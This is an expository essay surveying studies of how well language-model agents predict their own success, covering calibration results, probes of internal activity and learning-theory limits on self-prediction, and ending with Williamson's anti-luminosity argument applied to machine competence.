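In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in simulated indoor spaces such as kitchens and offices. Each model controlled a simulated body through 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. Before each task, the model listed which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave the probability that this list was exactly right.

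The models could reason at length before making this forecast, but that matters less here than on a short coding task, because reasoning alone is not enough to determine where the bread is or whether the model's hand will drop it.

The probabilities the models gave in advance had AUROCs from 0.715 for Gemini to 0.872 for GPT-6 Luna. These AUROCs measure how well the probabilities separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones, and only indirectly how well they separated success from failure. The two measures are probably close, because the models usually expected to meet nearly all the requirements, and a forecast of complete success is correct exactly when the model succeeds.

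Calibration was much worse. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 14 points for GPT-6.1 Terra to 55 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Yang and colleagues then fitted a simple curve for each model that adjusted its probabilities without changing their order, which reduced the errors to between 7 and 13 points. Much of the problem was therefore systematic overconfidence, which an outsider with a record of past results could correct.

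Some of the failures would have been hard to foresee, because the simulation sometimes made an action fail or a held object drop. This happened at least once in about half the runs. A forecast that ignored such events would be too optimistic even if the model knew exactly how well it performed without them. But the model's estimates should allow for them.

Models also made mistakes about what had already happened. In one run, the simulation made the model drop a piece of bread it had to eat. The model observed that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the model's simulated hunger had not changed. Such mistakes tended to make the models more confident that they would finish the task. This could explain some of the growing overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found on software problems, though they did not test for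 it.

*Last Step Matters* suggests that estimates during a long task can also be uninformative because agents often change their approach. In attempts that succeeded, the agents' final confidence was 15 points higher than their average over the first 70% of the task, and in attempts that failed it was 6 points lower. By the end, however, an agent is mostly judging work it has already done, so the improvement in its estimates does not show that it knew at the start what it could do.

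### Easy tasks and lucky attempts

An agent's confidence might predict which tasks it usually succeeds at, or which of its attempts at the same task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured these two kinds of prediction separately. An agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B made several attempts at each of many household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed.

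Hathidara measured how well an agent's confidence separates easy tasks from hard ones by averaging it over the attempts at each task and comparing the tasks. Over the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.825. Confidence was less able to separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.606 (95% interval 0.515 to 0.696), which is only just better than guessing.

The weaker result is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, and the outcome depends on random choices it has not yet made. Its best possible estimate before every attempt is 50%, so it cannot predict which attempts will succeed. Competence depends on the agent's chance of success on each task, so telling easy tasks from hard ones is the more relevant skill.

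But the first three steps include some feedback. Before the environment had responded to anything, the agent's AUROC across all attempts was 0.562. When Hathidara removed the randomness from the agent's choice of words, it gave a confidence of exactly 50% for all 64 tasks. Without training, then, the agent's confidence before starting a task was almost useless, and it learned which tasks were hard by starting on them.

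Hathidara then trained the agent using the eventual outcome of each attempt. If c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward for its confidence was

1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, saying 20% earns an average of 0.84, saying 50% earns 0.75, and saying 90% earns only 0.35. Four versions of the reward, each with some adjustment to keep the numbers from bunching together or at the extremes, gave these results:

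| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks from hard ones, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Good attempts from bad ones at one task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| All attempts, before any feedback | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |

The agent mainly gained the ability to rank tasks before it received any feedback. Only one version significantly improved the first measure, and none significantly improved the second. In a different set of text games, training did help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones early on, so the effect of training may depend on the environment.

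The expected calibration error, measured over all steps, fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But the agent had been far too confident, succeeding in only about 20% of its attempts, so it could become much better calibrated just by lowering all its estimates. As with the simulated robots, correcting the overall level of confidence is easier than learning which tasks one can do.

### Knowing when a tool is needed

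A model also needs to know which tasks it can do without tools. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18 models with a method called KAPRO. They first described a task and asked the model which tools it would need, without letting it start. They then gave it the task in an ordinary setting and recorded which tools it used. They scored each answer by how much the model's list of tools overlapped with the correct list.

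Nearly every model recognized when a task required tools, scoring about 97% to 99% on such tasks. The 398 tasks that required none, such as translation and summarizing, were much harder. GPT-4o recognized that it needed no tool on only 24% of these. GPT-5 did so on 94%, but when it performed the tasks, it often used tools anyway and did without them on only 59%.

These requests for unnecessary tools suggest that models can also underestimate themselves. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools, but reported needing none on only 13% of them. However, a model that requests a tool doesn't necessarily expect to fail without one. It may have learned to use whatever tools it is given, or it may use the tool to check an answer it already has.

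Li and colleagues based the correct answers about whether a tool was necessary on general limits of language models, such as having no access to live data. They did not run each model without tools to see whether it succeeded, so a model could score well by knowing what language models can usually do, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

### Hard for this model or hard for everyone

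In most of the results above, too, a model may have predicted its success simply by judging how difficult the task was. For the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model could solve or that every model failed, with small changes for the two newest models. The models therefore didn't differ in which tasks they could solve, and self-knowledge could have added almost nothing to a judgment of difficulty.

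Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On those that only B got right, B's was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. Each model was 5 to 7 points more confident than the other on the questions that only it got right. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the difference is small.

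Each model was also trained to predict the other's success. A and B predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. For B's successes, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Self-knowledge should have given each model an advantage in predicting its own success.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind. They gave a model a question and recorded its internal activity before it answered. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity whether the model would answer correctly. In a version of cross-prediction, they also trained probes to predict the same model's success from the activity of a different model that had read the same question.

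The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. On the full sets, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. Gemma's activity had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but it was also usually the best for predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

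Ashuach and colleagues suggest that agreement between models masked a real advantage of probing a model's own activity. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. If Gemma's activity shows whether Gemma can answer a question correctly, a probe can use it to predict Llama's success quite well without any information about Llama, because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions.

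To remove this shortcut, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity gave a small but fairly consistent advantage over other models' activity. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the gain in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the three factual sets and less consistent on the third. In math, a model's own activity still gave no advantage, and on one set other models' activity usually gave better predictions.

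This difference makes sense because whether a model remembers the capital of a small country may depend on details of its training, while the difficulty of a math problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. For example, the small models failed at multiplication when there was a lot of carrying, and anyone can count the carries. The advantage on facts also grew in the models' later layers, which would fit memory retrieval.

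Even on factual questions, the advantage had little practical value. The reported gains imply that on the two clearest factual sets, probes using a model's own activity had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where models disagreed. These probes did better than the others, but not much better than guessing. A probe also shows only that a model's activity contains some information, which the model may be unable to use when asked how likely it is to succeed.

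### People's insight into their abilities

People are not especially good at judging their own abilities either. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities, such as intelligence, sports ability and medical skill, with measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29.

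If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating performs better only about 59% of the time. This resembles an AUROC of 0.59, but the comparison with models is loose. Zell and Krizan's figure measures whether people who think they are better than others really are, while the AUROCs above mostly measure whether one model can tell which tasks it will succeed at.

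People rated their own skills more accurately when the skill was specific rather than broad, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. A question about three-digit multiplication meets most of these conditions, and more of them than a question about being "good at math".

Barkan and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Trent Cash and colleagues, in which people and models predicted their own performance on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually about as accurate as the people, or more accurate. But according to Liu and colleagues, the same research found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

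## Why self-prediction carries generalization error

Kadavath and colleagues' models learned to predict their success on trivia but predicted their success on school math poorly. Binder and colleagues' models learned to predict short outputs but not long ones. Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions about new cases from a sample of old ones, helps explain when failures like these are avoidable. Its theorems come from work on programs that sort emails or recognize images, but applying them to self-knowledge seems fairly safe because they hold for any predictor of any property, including a system that predicts its own behavior.

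Let f be the system's policy and P the property to predict. The self-predictor h takes an input x and guesses P(f(x)) without being given the result. If P is "the answer is even", h is right about 482 × 739 when it guesses "even" and the system goes on to write 356,198. To predict success, let P(f(x)) be 1 if the system's answer to x is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error of h over a distribution D is the probability that it is wrong about a new input from D:

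err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ P(f(x))]

If the system samples its outputs at random, this probability covers the choice of output as well as the choice of x.

A predictor can have a low error with little self-knowledge. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of its three-digit products right, so always predicting failure would give an error of only about 26.5%. But the error limits how wrong a system can be about its competence, because the share of inputs on which h predicts success differs from the true success rate R by at most err_D(h). If h predicts success on 97% of products and has an error of 4%, then R is at least 93%, which is enough to establish competence at θ = 90% but not at θ = 95%.

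A self-predictor can be wrong because it is based on too few results, because those results came from a different range of inputs, or because the system works differently when it predicts than when it does the task.

### Too few results

Suppose a system attempts 300 random three-digit products and gets them all right. If its true success rate were 99%, this would happen about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and at lower rates it would happen less often. The result therefore supports a rate of about 99% or more at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, which gives a lower limit no higher than the true rate at least 95% of the time.

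After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Fifty operations without the complication are still compatible with a risk of 6%.

If there are some failures, one can use Hoeffding's inequality, which the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) proves. For n independent trials with an observed success rate R̂,

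Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 1,000 trials this is about 0.043, so the observed rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence. For the 3,000 products that Bolton and colleagues ran, the margin is 2.5 points, which puts Qwen3.5-2B's true rate between about 24% and 29%.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the observed rate, so it is too cautious when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 300 successes in a row, its one-sided version supports a success rate of only 93%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urges researchers to report a "test set bound" instead. This is the highest error rate that would still leave, say, a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed. Here it is 1%, which gives the 99% success rate above.

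Small differences take many trials to detect. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.8 million random trials to distinguish a success rate of 94.9% from one of 95%, more than twice the number of pairs that exist. A calculation that uses the fact that the rate is near 95% still requires roughly 180,000.

### Choosing a predictor after seeing the results

These bounds assume that someone fixed the predictor before the test. More often, people look at the results and then choose the rule that fits best. Suppose they choose among 20 rules of the form "this model succeeds if the product needs at most k carries". One of these rules may fit the 3,000 results well partly by luck.

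The correction is simple to derive. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by ε or more to e^(−2nε²). With |H| candidate rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is no more than |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h satisfies

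err_D(h) ≤ êrr(h) + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here êrr(h) is the rule's error on the n inputs in the test. |H| is the number of rules that someone could have chosen, including those they rejected. δ is the chance that the bound fails, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. The square root is the margin to add to the observed error. It shrinks as n grows and increases with the number of candidates, though only slowly, because |H| appears inside a logarithm. With 3,000 results and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

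| Candidate rules | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 2.2 |
| 20 rules about carrying | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰, all rules that 1,000 yes-or-no choices can specify | 34 |
| 2⁸¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, every possible pattern of success and failure | Over 100 |

The bound in the last row is useless. If every pattern is a candidate, including quus-like ones that match all the results so far, a good fit to 3,000 results is no evidence about the rest. Generalizing requires restricting the candidates, or at least preferring some to others.

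A language model uses billions of weights to predict its own behavior, so training could have produced an enormous number of different predictors, and this bound gives no useful guarantee based on the training data. After training, however, an experimenter can treat the model as a single predictor and test it on fresh inputs, which brings the margin back to 2.2 points. *Machine Learning* stresses that data already used to choose the predictor is not fresh, even if it is called a "test set". The model also has to stay the same, since further training can change both f and h.

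### Tests from only part of the range

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the range of inputs that supplied the evidence and the range that the prediction is about. Suppose all the tests use numbers from 100 to 499, and the system has correctly multiplied every ordered pair of them. There are 400 of these numbers, so the tests cover 160,000 of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers.

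Suppose a system has correctly multiplied all 160,000 pairs of three-digit numbers below 500. Its success rate on all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers could still be anywhere from about 20%, if it gets the other 650,000 wrong, to 100%, if it gets them right. It has no results for 482 × 739, for example, because 739 is outside the tested range. More tests from the same range would not narrow the estimate. By contrast, 300 correct answers on 300 pairs drawn at random from the whole range would support an overall rate of about 99%.

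A system's accuracy could plausibly decline moderately once numbers reach 500, though nobody would expect it to fail completely at that point. The models that Bolton and colleagues tested did worse as carrying increased, and numbers that begin with 1 to 4 tend to need less carrying. Anyone who expects the success to continue is assuming something about how the system multiplies, and the number of past successes alone cannot justify that assumption.

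Learning theorists have worked out what sort of assumption would be enough. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bound a predictor's error on a target range T by its error on a source range S. Leaving out a term for the size of the samples, the bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two ranges distribute their inputs, counting only differences that matter to the candidate predictors. Anyone can estimate it by comparing inputs, without running the system. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single candidate has on the two ranges. If one rule about carrying predicts the system well for both small and large numbers, λ is small. Measuring λ requires some results from the target range, so in practice people have to assume it is small.

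Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler bound that counts every difference between the ranges. In the multiplication example, its divergence term is about 1.6, so the bound on the error exceeds 100% and doesn't exclude any error rate.

### Looking at the new inputs

A system may be able to look at new inputs before it has any results for them. It can see that 739 is larger than any number in its tests, and perhaps adjust its prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues study a learner in this position, with labeled examples from the source range but only unlabeled ones from the target range. In self-prediction, a label records whether the system succeeded or failed on an input.

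Their central example uses alternating points on a line, and it adapts easily to multiplication. Suppose the first number is odd in every test and even in every new problem. Two systems always succeed when the first number is odd, but when it is even, one always succeeds and the other always fails. A predictor gets the same evidence about both systems from the tests, so it makes the same predictions about them. Each prediction about a new problem is right for one system and wrong for the other, so the predictor's two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

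This happens even though the odd and even numbers are spread almost identically over the range and neither system changes. Each input therefore has the same chance of success during testing and afterwards, an assumption called *covariate shift*. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with either similar ranges or a small λ is not enough to guarantee a good predictor. Similar ranges and a small λ together are enough, as the earlier bound shows.

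These theorems are about learning to predict individual labels, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating overall accuracy is just as hard in general. Without restrictions on the classifier, complete knowledge of the source range and of the new inputs determines the classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if it also determines how the labels depend on them. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

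Suppose a model's past problems were half easy-looking and half hard-looking, and that it solved 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 70% overall. Only 20% of its new problems look easy. There are at least two ways to estimate its new success rate, following a contrast that Garg and colleagues draw:

- Perhaps a problem's appearance is as good a guide as before. The model then solves 90% of the easy-looking problems and 50% of the others, for an overall rate of 58%.
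- Perhaps the problems it solves look the way they did before, and so do the problems it fails, but there are more failures. Before, 64% of its successes and 17% of its failures looked easy. The overall share of easy-looking problems can only fall to 20% if the success rate falls to 7%.

Both estimates fit everything the model has seen. To choose between 58% and 7%, it would need new results or a reason to expect one kind of shift rather than another.

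Garg and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence in each output. They choose a threshold so that, on the old data, the share of outputs above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of outputs above the same threshold on the new data is then their estimate. On a range of mostly image datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts in the data. It requires running the model on the new inputs, but nobody has to mark its answers.

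The impossibility results therefore show only that a system can't know how well it does outside its tested range from the old results and the new inputs alone, without an assumption that connects the two.

### Guarantees for a single input

A system may know its overall success rate but not whether it will succeed on a particular problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues give a similar example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

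Conformal prediction can guarantee the 95% average with almost no assumptions. Roughly, it measures how far off earlier predictions were and makes each new range wide enough to cover 95% of such errors. The guarantee holds however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions lead to wide ranges.

A guarantee for each individual patient is much harder. If a method must guarantee 95% coverage for every patient, whatever the relation between patients and outcomes, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average for almost every patient. This is because a finite sample will almost certainly include nobody exactly like a given patient, and patients who are only similar may respond quite differently.

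Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the 95% hold for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Even then, no method does substantially better than making the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time on average. Useful guarantees are possible if one chooses simple enough groups in advance, such as men under 25.

These proofs assume that no single input has a positive probability, as with measurements on a continuous scale. Their result does not apply directly to multiplying two three-digit numbers, because there are only 810,000 such problems. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with a finite number of inputs, the width of assumption-free intervals for each input's average outcome can shrink toward zero as the number of tests grows.

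*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies intervals for quantities like a system's chance of success on a new input. It shows that the intervals can become narrow only if the number of inputs is much smaller than the square of the number of tests. For 810,000 equally likely products, this requires many more than 900 tests, since 900 is the square root of 810,000. With far fewer random tests than that, probably no product comes up twice, so the results can't show whether a system that succeeded on a product always does so or was just lucky. Repeats start to provide this information when there are many more than 900 tests, even though most products are still untested.

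Lee and Barber's lower limit on the width depends on how random the outcomes are, and it is zero for a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But without further assumptions, such a system's results on other products do not determine whether it gets 482 × 739 right.

This limit matters less for competence than distribution shift does. Competence is an average over a range, and random tests can usefully bound it. Predictions about particular products still depend on assumptions that connect one product to another.

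### Simulated and actual runs

A system could avoid relying on past results by simulating its answer to each new input. Call the simulated output f̃(x). A prediction can then be wrong only if the system misreads its simulated output or the simulated output differs from the actual one in the relevant property. This gives the bound

err_D(h) ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ P(f̃(x))] + Pr[P(f̃(x)) ≠ P(f(x))]

If the system misreads 2% of its simulations and 10% of them don't match the actual run, its error is at most 12%.

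A model's simulation of its own answer can differ systematically from the answer it would actually give, and running more simulations would repeat the error. The prompt "482 × 739 =" and the question "Would you get 482 × 739 right?" put a model in different states. The model may have to simulate in a single pass an answer that actually takes several, or it may have a calculator in only one of the two cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrongly predicted that a misleading statement would not change their answers, may have had this sort of problem.

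Random sampling can also make a model's prediction differ from its behavior. Suppose a model that samples its answers gets a particular multiplication problem right 60% of the time. Even if it predicts the result by simulating itself perfectly, the simulation is a separate sample, so one succeeds and the other fails with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Predicting success every time would be wrong only 40% of the time, which is the lowest error rate any advance prediction could achieve.

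*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this. A probe read the activity of a model that passes text through the same layers several times, and predicted which option the model's answer would end in. When two sampled answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer with its own option only 54% of the time (95% interval 47% to 61%), not clearly better than guessing. The probe may have been poor, or the activity may not yet have reflected the difference between the answers.

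Randomness matters much less when a model predicts its competence than when it predicts a single answer. A model with a 60% chance of getting a multiplication problem right may succeed or fail in any one run, but over thousands of problems the randomness largely averages out. Systematic errors remain however many problems the model simulates. For example, if it simulates its answers as if it had a calculator, it will overestimate its ability without one.

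### Reading a model's own activity

All this may seem to apply only to a predictor that observes the system from outside. A system that can read its own weights and activity has the policy itself, not just a sample of the results. But running the policy still covers only one input at a time. To predict success without a full run, the system has to interpret some of its activity:

h(x) = g(a(x))

A system can predict its own behavior on an input x by applying a rule g to a(x), its activity after reading x. Even if the system reads a(x) without error, g has to be right for new inputs. If g comes from training or from experience with other inputs, it can have the same kinds of error as any other predictor.

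Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how well such a rule carries over from one kind of question to another. They gave six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, questions from a trivia dataset and recorded each model's activity at the last token of the question, before it wrote anything. They averaged the activity over the questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁), did the same for the others (μ₀), and used the difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ as a "correctness direction". A new question's score is how far its activity lies along this direction:

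score(x) = (a(x) − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The models answered at temperature 0, so randomness in the output did not limit the predictions.

They then used the same direction on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they trained a second predictor that saw only the text of the trivia questions, and they asked the models directly for their confidence. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models:

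| Questions | Direction from trivia | Predictor using the text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School math problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

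On trivia itself, a predictor trained on the text alone usually did slightly better than the direction in the model's activity, but the direction carried over much better to cities, birth years and simple arithmetic. The models' activity therefore contained information that their stated confidence mostly did not express and that a predictor trained on the text could not easily recover. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence on simple arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

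About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as more than 48,000. But on school math problems, the direction performed close to guessing no matter how many trivia questions were used to find it. Likewise, in the multiplication example, more tests from the wrong range made no difference.

Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly unrelated to each other, and some did not transfer well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that these directions pick up cues specific to a dataset. For example, a direction learned from questions about cities might track whether a city is famous, which would not help with arithmetic questions.

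Later work has found weaker transfer. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), Jafar, Ghani and colleagues trained probes to predict Gemma-3-4B's errors on nine collections of medical questions and five of reading-comprehension questions. The average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 when they moved a probe from one medical collection to another, and from 0.759 to 0.709 between reading collections. Probes moved between medical questions and reading comprehension did no better than chance.

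When Jafar and colleagues trained a probe on all the medical collections except one, its AUROC on the remaining collection rose to 0.627, about as good as a probe trained on that collection. It rose further, to 0.678, when the probe used only 250 of the 2,560 numbers that describe the model's activity, even though they chose the 250 at random. The bound for a finite class would suggest this result, because a probe with fewer numbers has fewer ways to fit accidents of its training data.

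Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. On new datasets, a probe for a Llama model kept 81% of this advantage, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it. Even a probe that transfers may not detect anything specific to the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that follow from a set of premises. A predictor using four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe of the models' activity before they answered.

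A probe can also transfer well while tracking something other than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases in which a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained to detect correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In all four models, the part of the signal that tracked the model's own judgment transferred between math and factual questions, but the part associated with correctness did not. These probes read activity from complete answers, so they do not test whether a model can predict its performance in advance. Still, a system that used a similar signal to predict its own performance might detect only how confident it is, and not whether that confidence is justified.

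### When inside access helps

Access to a model's internal activity helps prediction most when that activity already contains the property being predicted. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds that probes can often predict which option a model will choose with more than 90% accuracy. The choice is the model's next output, so much of the computation that produces it may already be complete in the activity that the probe reads. Probes for the correct option were less accurate, since the model's activity determines its answer but not which option is correct.

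Access to output probabilities can also remove sampling uncertainty. If a model would write "356,198" 60% of the time, an outsider who only sees its answers needs about 1,000 samples to estimate this to within 4.3 points. Someone who can read the model's probabilities can feed it the prompt followed by "356,198" and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get exactly 60%. But to treat this as the model's chance of being right, they have to know that 356,198 is the correct product. A model that could reliably work out the product would have little need to estimate its chance of getting it right.

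The trivia direction may have worked well for cities and birth years because a model's activity shows whether it has stored a fact. This explanation would also fit Ashuach and colleagues' results. But a model that used such a signal would still need evidence that it is reliable on new kinds of questions. Results from several kinds of questions would be better evidence than more results from one kind.

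A system that can run an exact copy of itself under the same conditions, without randomness, can perfectly predict its answer to any chosen input, because the simulated and actual runs match. To predict its answers to inputs the copy has not attempted, without generalizing from a sample, the system would have to reason from its weights to a conclusion about every input at once, which would amount to a proof about its own policy.

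## The argument that competence is not luminous

Competence is not luminous if a system can be competent without being in a position to know it, however carefully it considers the question. A system that judges its success rate from a sample can get the rate slightly wrong, but that error alone doesn't show that such cases exist. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson looks for them at the border, where a condition is about to stop holding.

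### The slowly warming person

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she does nothing but consider whether she feels cold. Her feelings change so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. The moments from dawn to noon, spaced one millisecond apart, are t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ.

Williamson (1996) published an early version of the argument in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In the form that Srinivasan and Berker give it, it consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

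- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at tᵢ, she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.
- **Margin:** if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.
- **First case:** she feels cold at t₀.
- **Last case:** she does not feel cold at tₙ.

Strictly, luminosity says only that she is in a position to know. But she is already doing everything she can to decide the question, so if she is in a position to know, she knows. (One might doubt that anyone can decide anything in a millisecond. Berker points out that spacing the cases further apart solves this.)

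The contradiction comes from going back and forth between the first two claims. She feels cold at t₀, so by Luminosity she knows it, so by Margin she feels cold at t₁. By Luminosity she knows that too, and so on:

cold at t₀ → knows at t₀ → cold at t₁ → knows at t₁ → … → cold at tₙ

After 21.6 million rounds of this reasoning, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the last claim. The first and last cases are part of the story, so either Luminosity or Margin is false. Williamson keeps Margin and rejects Luminosity.

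The argument applies to more than feeling cold. It requires only a gradual series that starts where a condition holds and ends where it doesn't, such as a pain that slowly fades. Berker's other examples include a computer screen that looks more and more blurred, and two synonyms whose meanings gradually diverge.

### Safety

Williamson supports Margin with the idea that knowledge requires *safety*, so a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Berker describes someone who buys a lottery ticket and decides, out of sheer pessimism, that it will lose. It does lose, but she didn't know it would, because the balls could easily have bounced differently. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining. But a prankster has put up a screen outside showing a picture of rain, so she would have believed the same thing if the rain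 had just stopped.

More exactly, someone knows p in a given case only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe p. Similarity depends partly on how they came to believe it. If I see the rain for myself, it doesn't matter that a friend might have lied to me about it.

Nobody has a definition of "sufficiently similar" that would settle every dispute. Williamson thinks people cannot judge which cases are similar enough without also judging what someone knows, and Srinivasan admits that a determined opponent can always deny that two cases are similar enough.

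At the last millisecond when the woman feels cold, she truly believes that she feels cold. A millisecond later she feels almost exactly the same and could easily still believe it, but this belief would be false. Her earlier belief, though true, is therefore too lucky to be knowledge. So at that last millisecond she feels cold without knowing it, even though she has thought about it as carefully as she can.

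### A series of systems

Williamson thinks the argument works for almost any condition, though he did not apply it to competence in this form. *Why Williamson's Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment*, published by 3:16am, applies it in a related way to whether someone has met a standard.

Imagine a series of systems that multiply three-digit numbers. The first, S₀, gets 99.9% of the 810,000 ordered pairs right. Each later system fails on the same products as the one before it and on 81 more, so the success rate falls by 0.01 percentage points at every step. The last system, S₄₉₉₀, gets 50% right. If competence means a success rate of at least 95%, the last competent system is S₄₉₀, which gets exactly 769,500 products right. The next system, S₄₉₁, gets 769,419 right and is not competent.

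Each system attempts 1,000 products drawn at random, and a program marks its answers. It can then think about the results for as long as it likes before deciding whether it is competent. All the systems decide in the same way, and for now none of them can run more tests. The four claims become:

- **Luminosity:** if Sᵢ is competent, it knows that it is competent.
- **Margin:** if Sᵢ knows that it is competent, Sᵢ₊₁ is competent.
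- **First case:** S₀ is competent.
- **Last case:** S₄₉₉₀ is not competent.

These lead to a contradiction in the same way as before. There is also a shorter argument, because we know where the border in the series is. If S₄₉₀ knew that it was competent, then by Margin S₄₉₁ would be competent too. S₄₉₁ is not competent, so S₄₉₀ doesn't know that it is competent. But S₄₉₀ is competent, so Luminosity is false.

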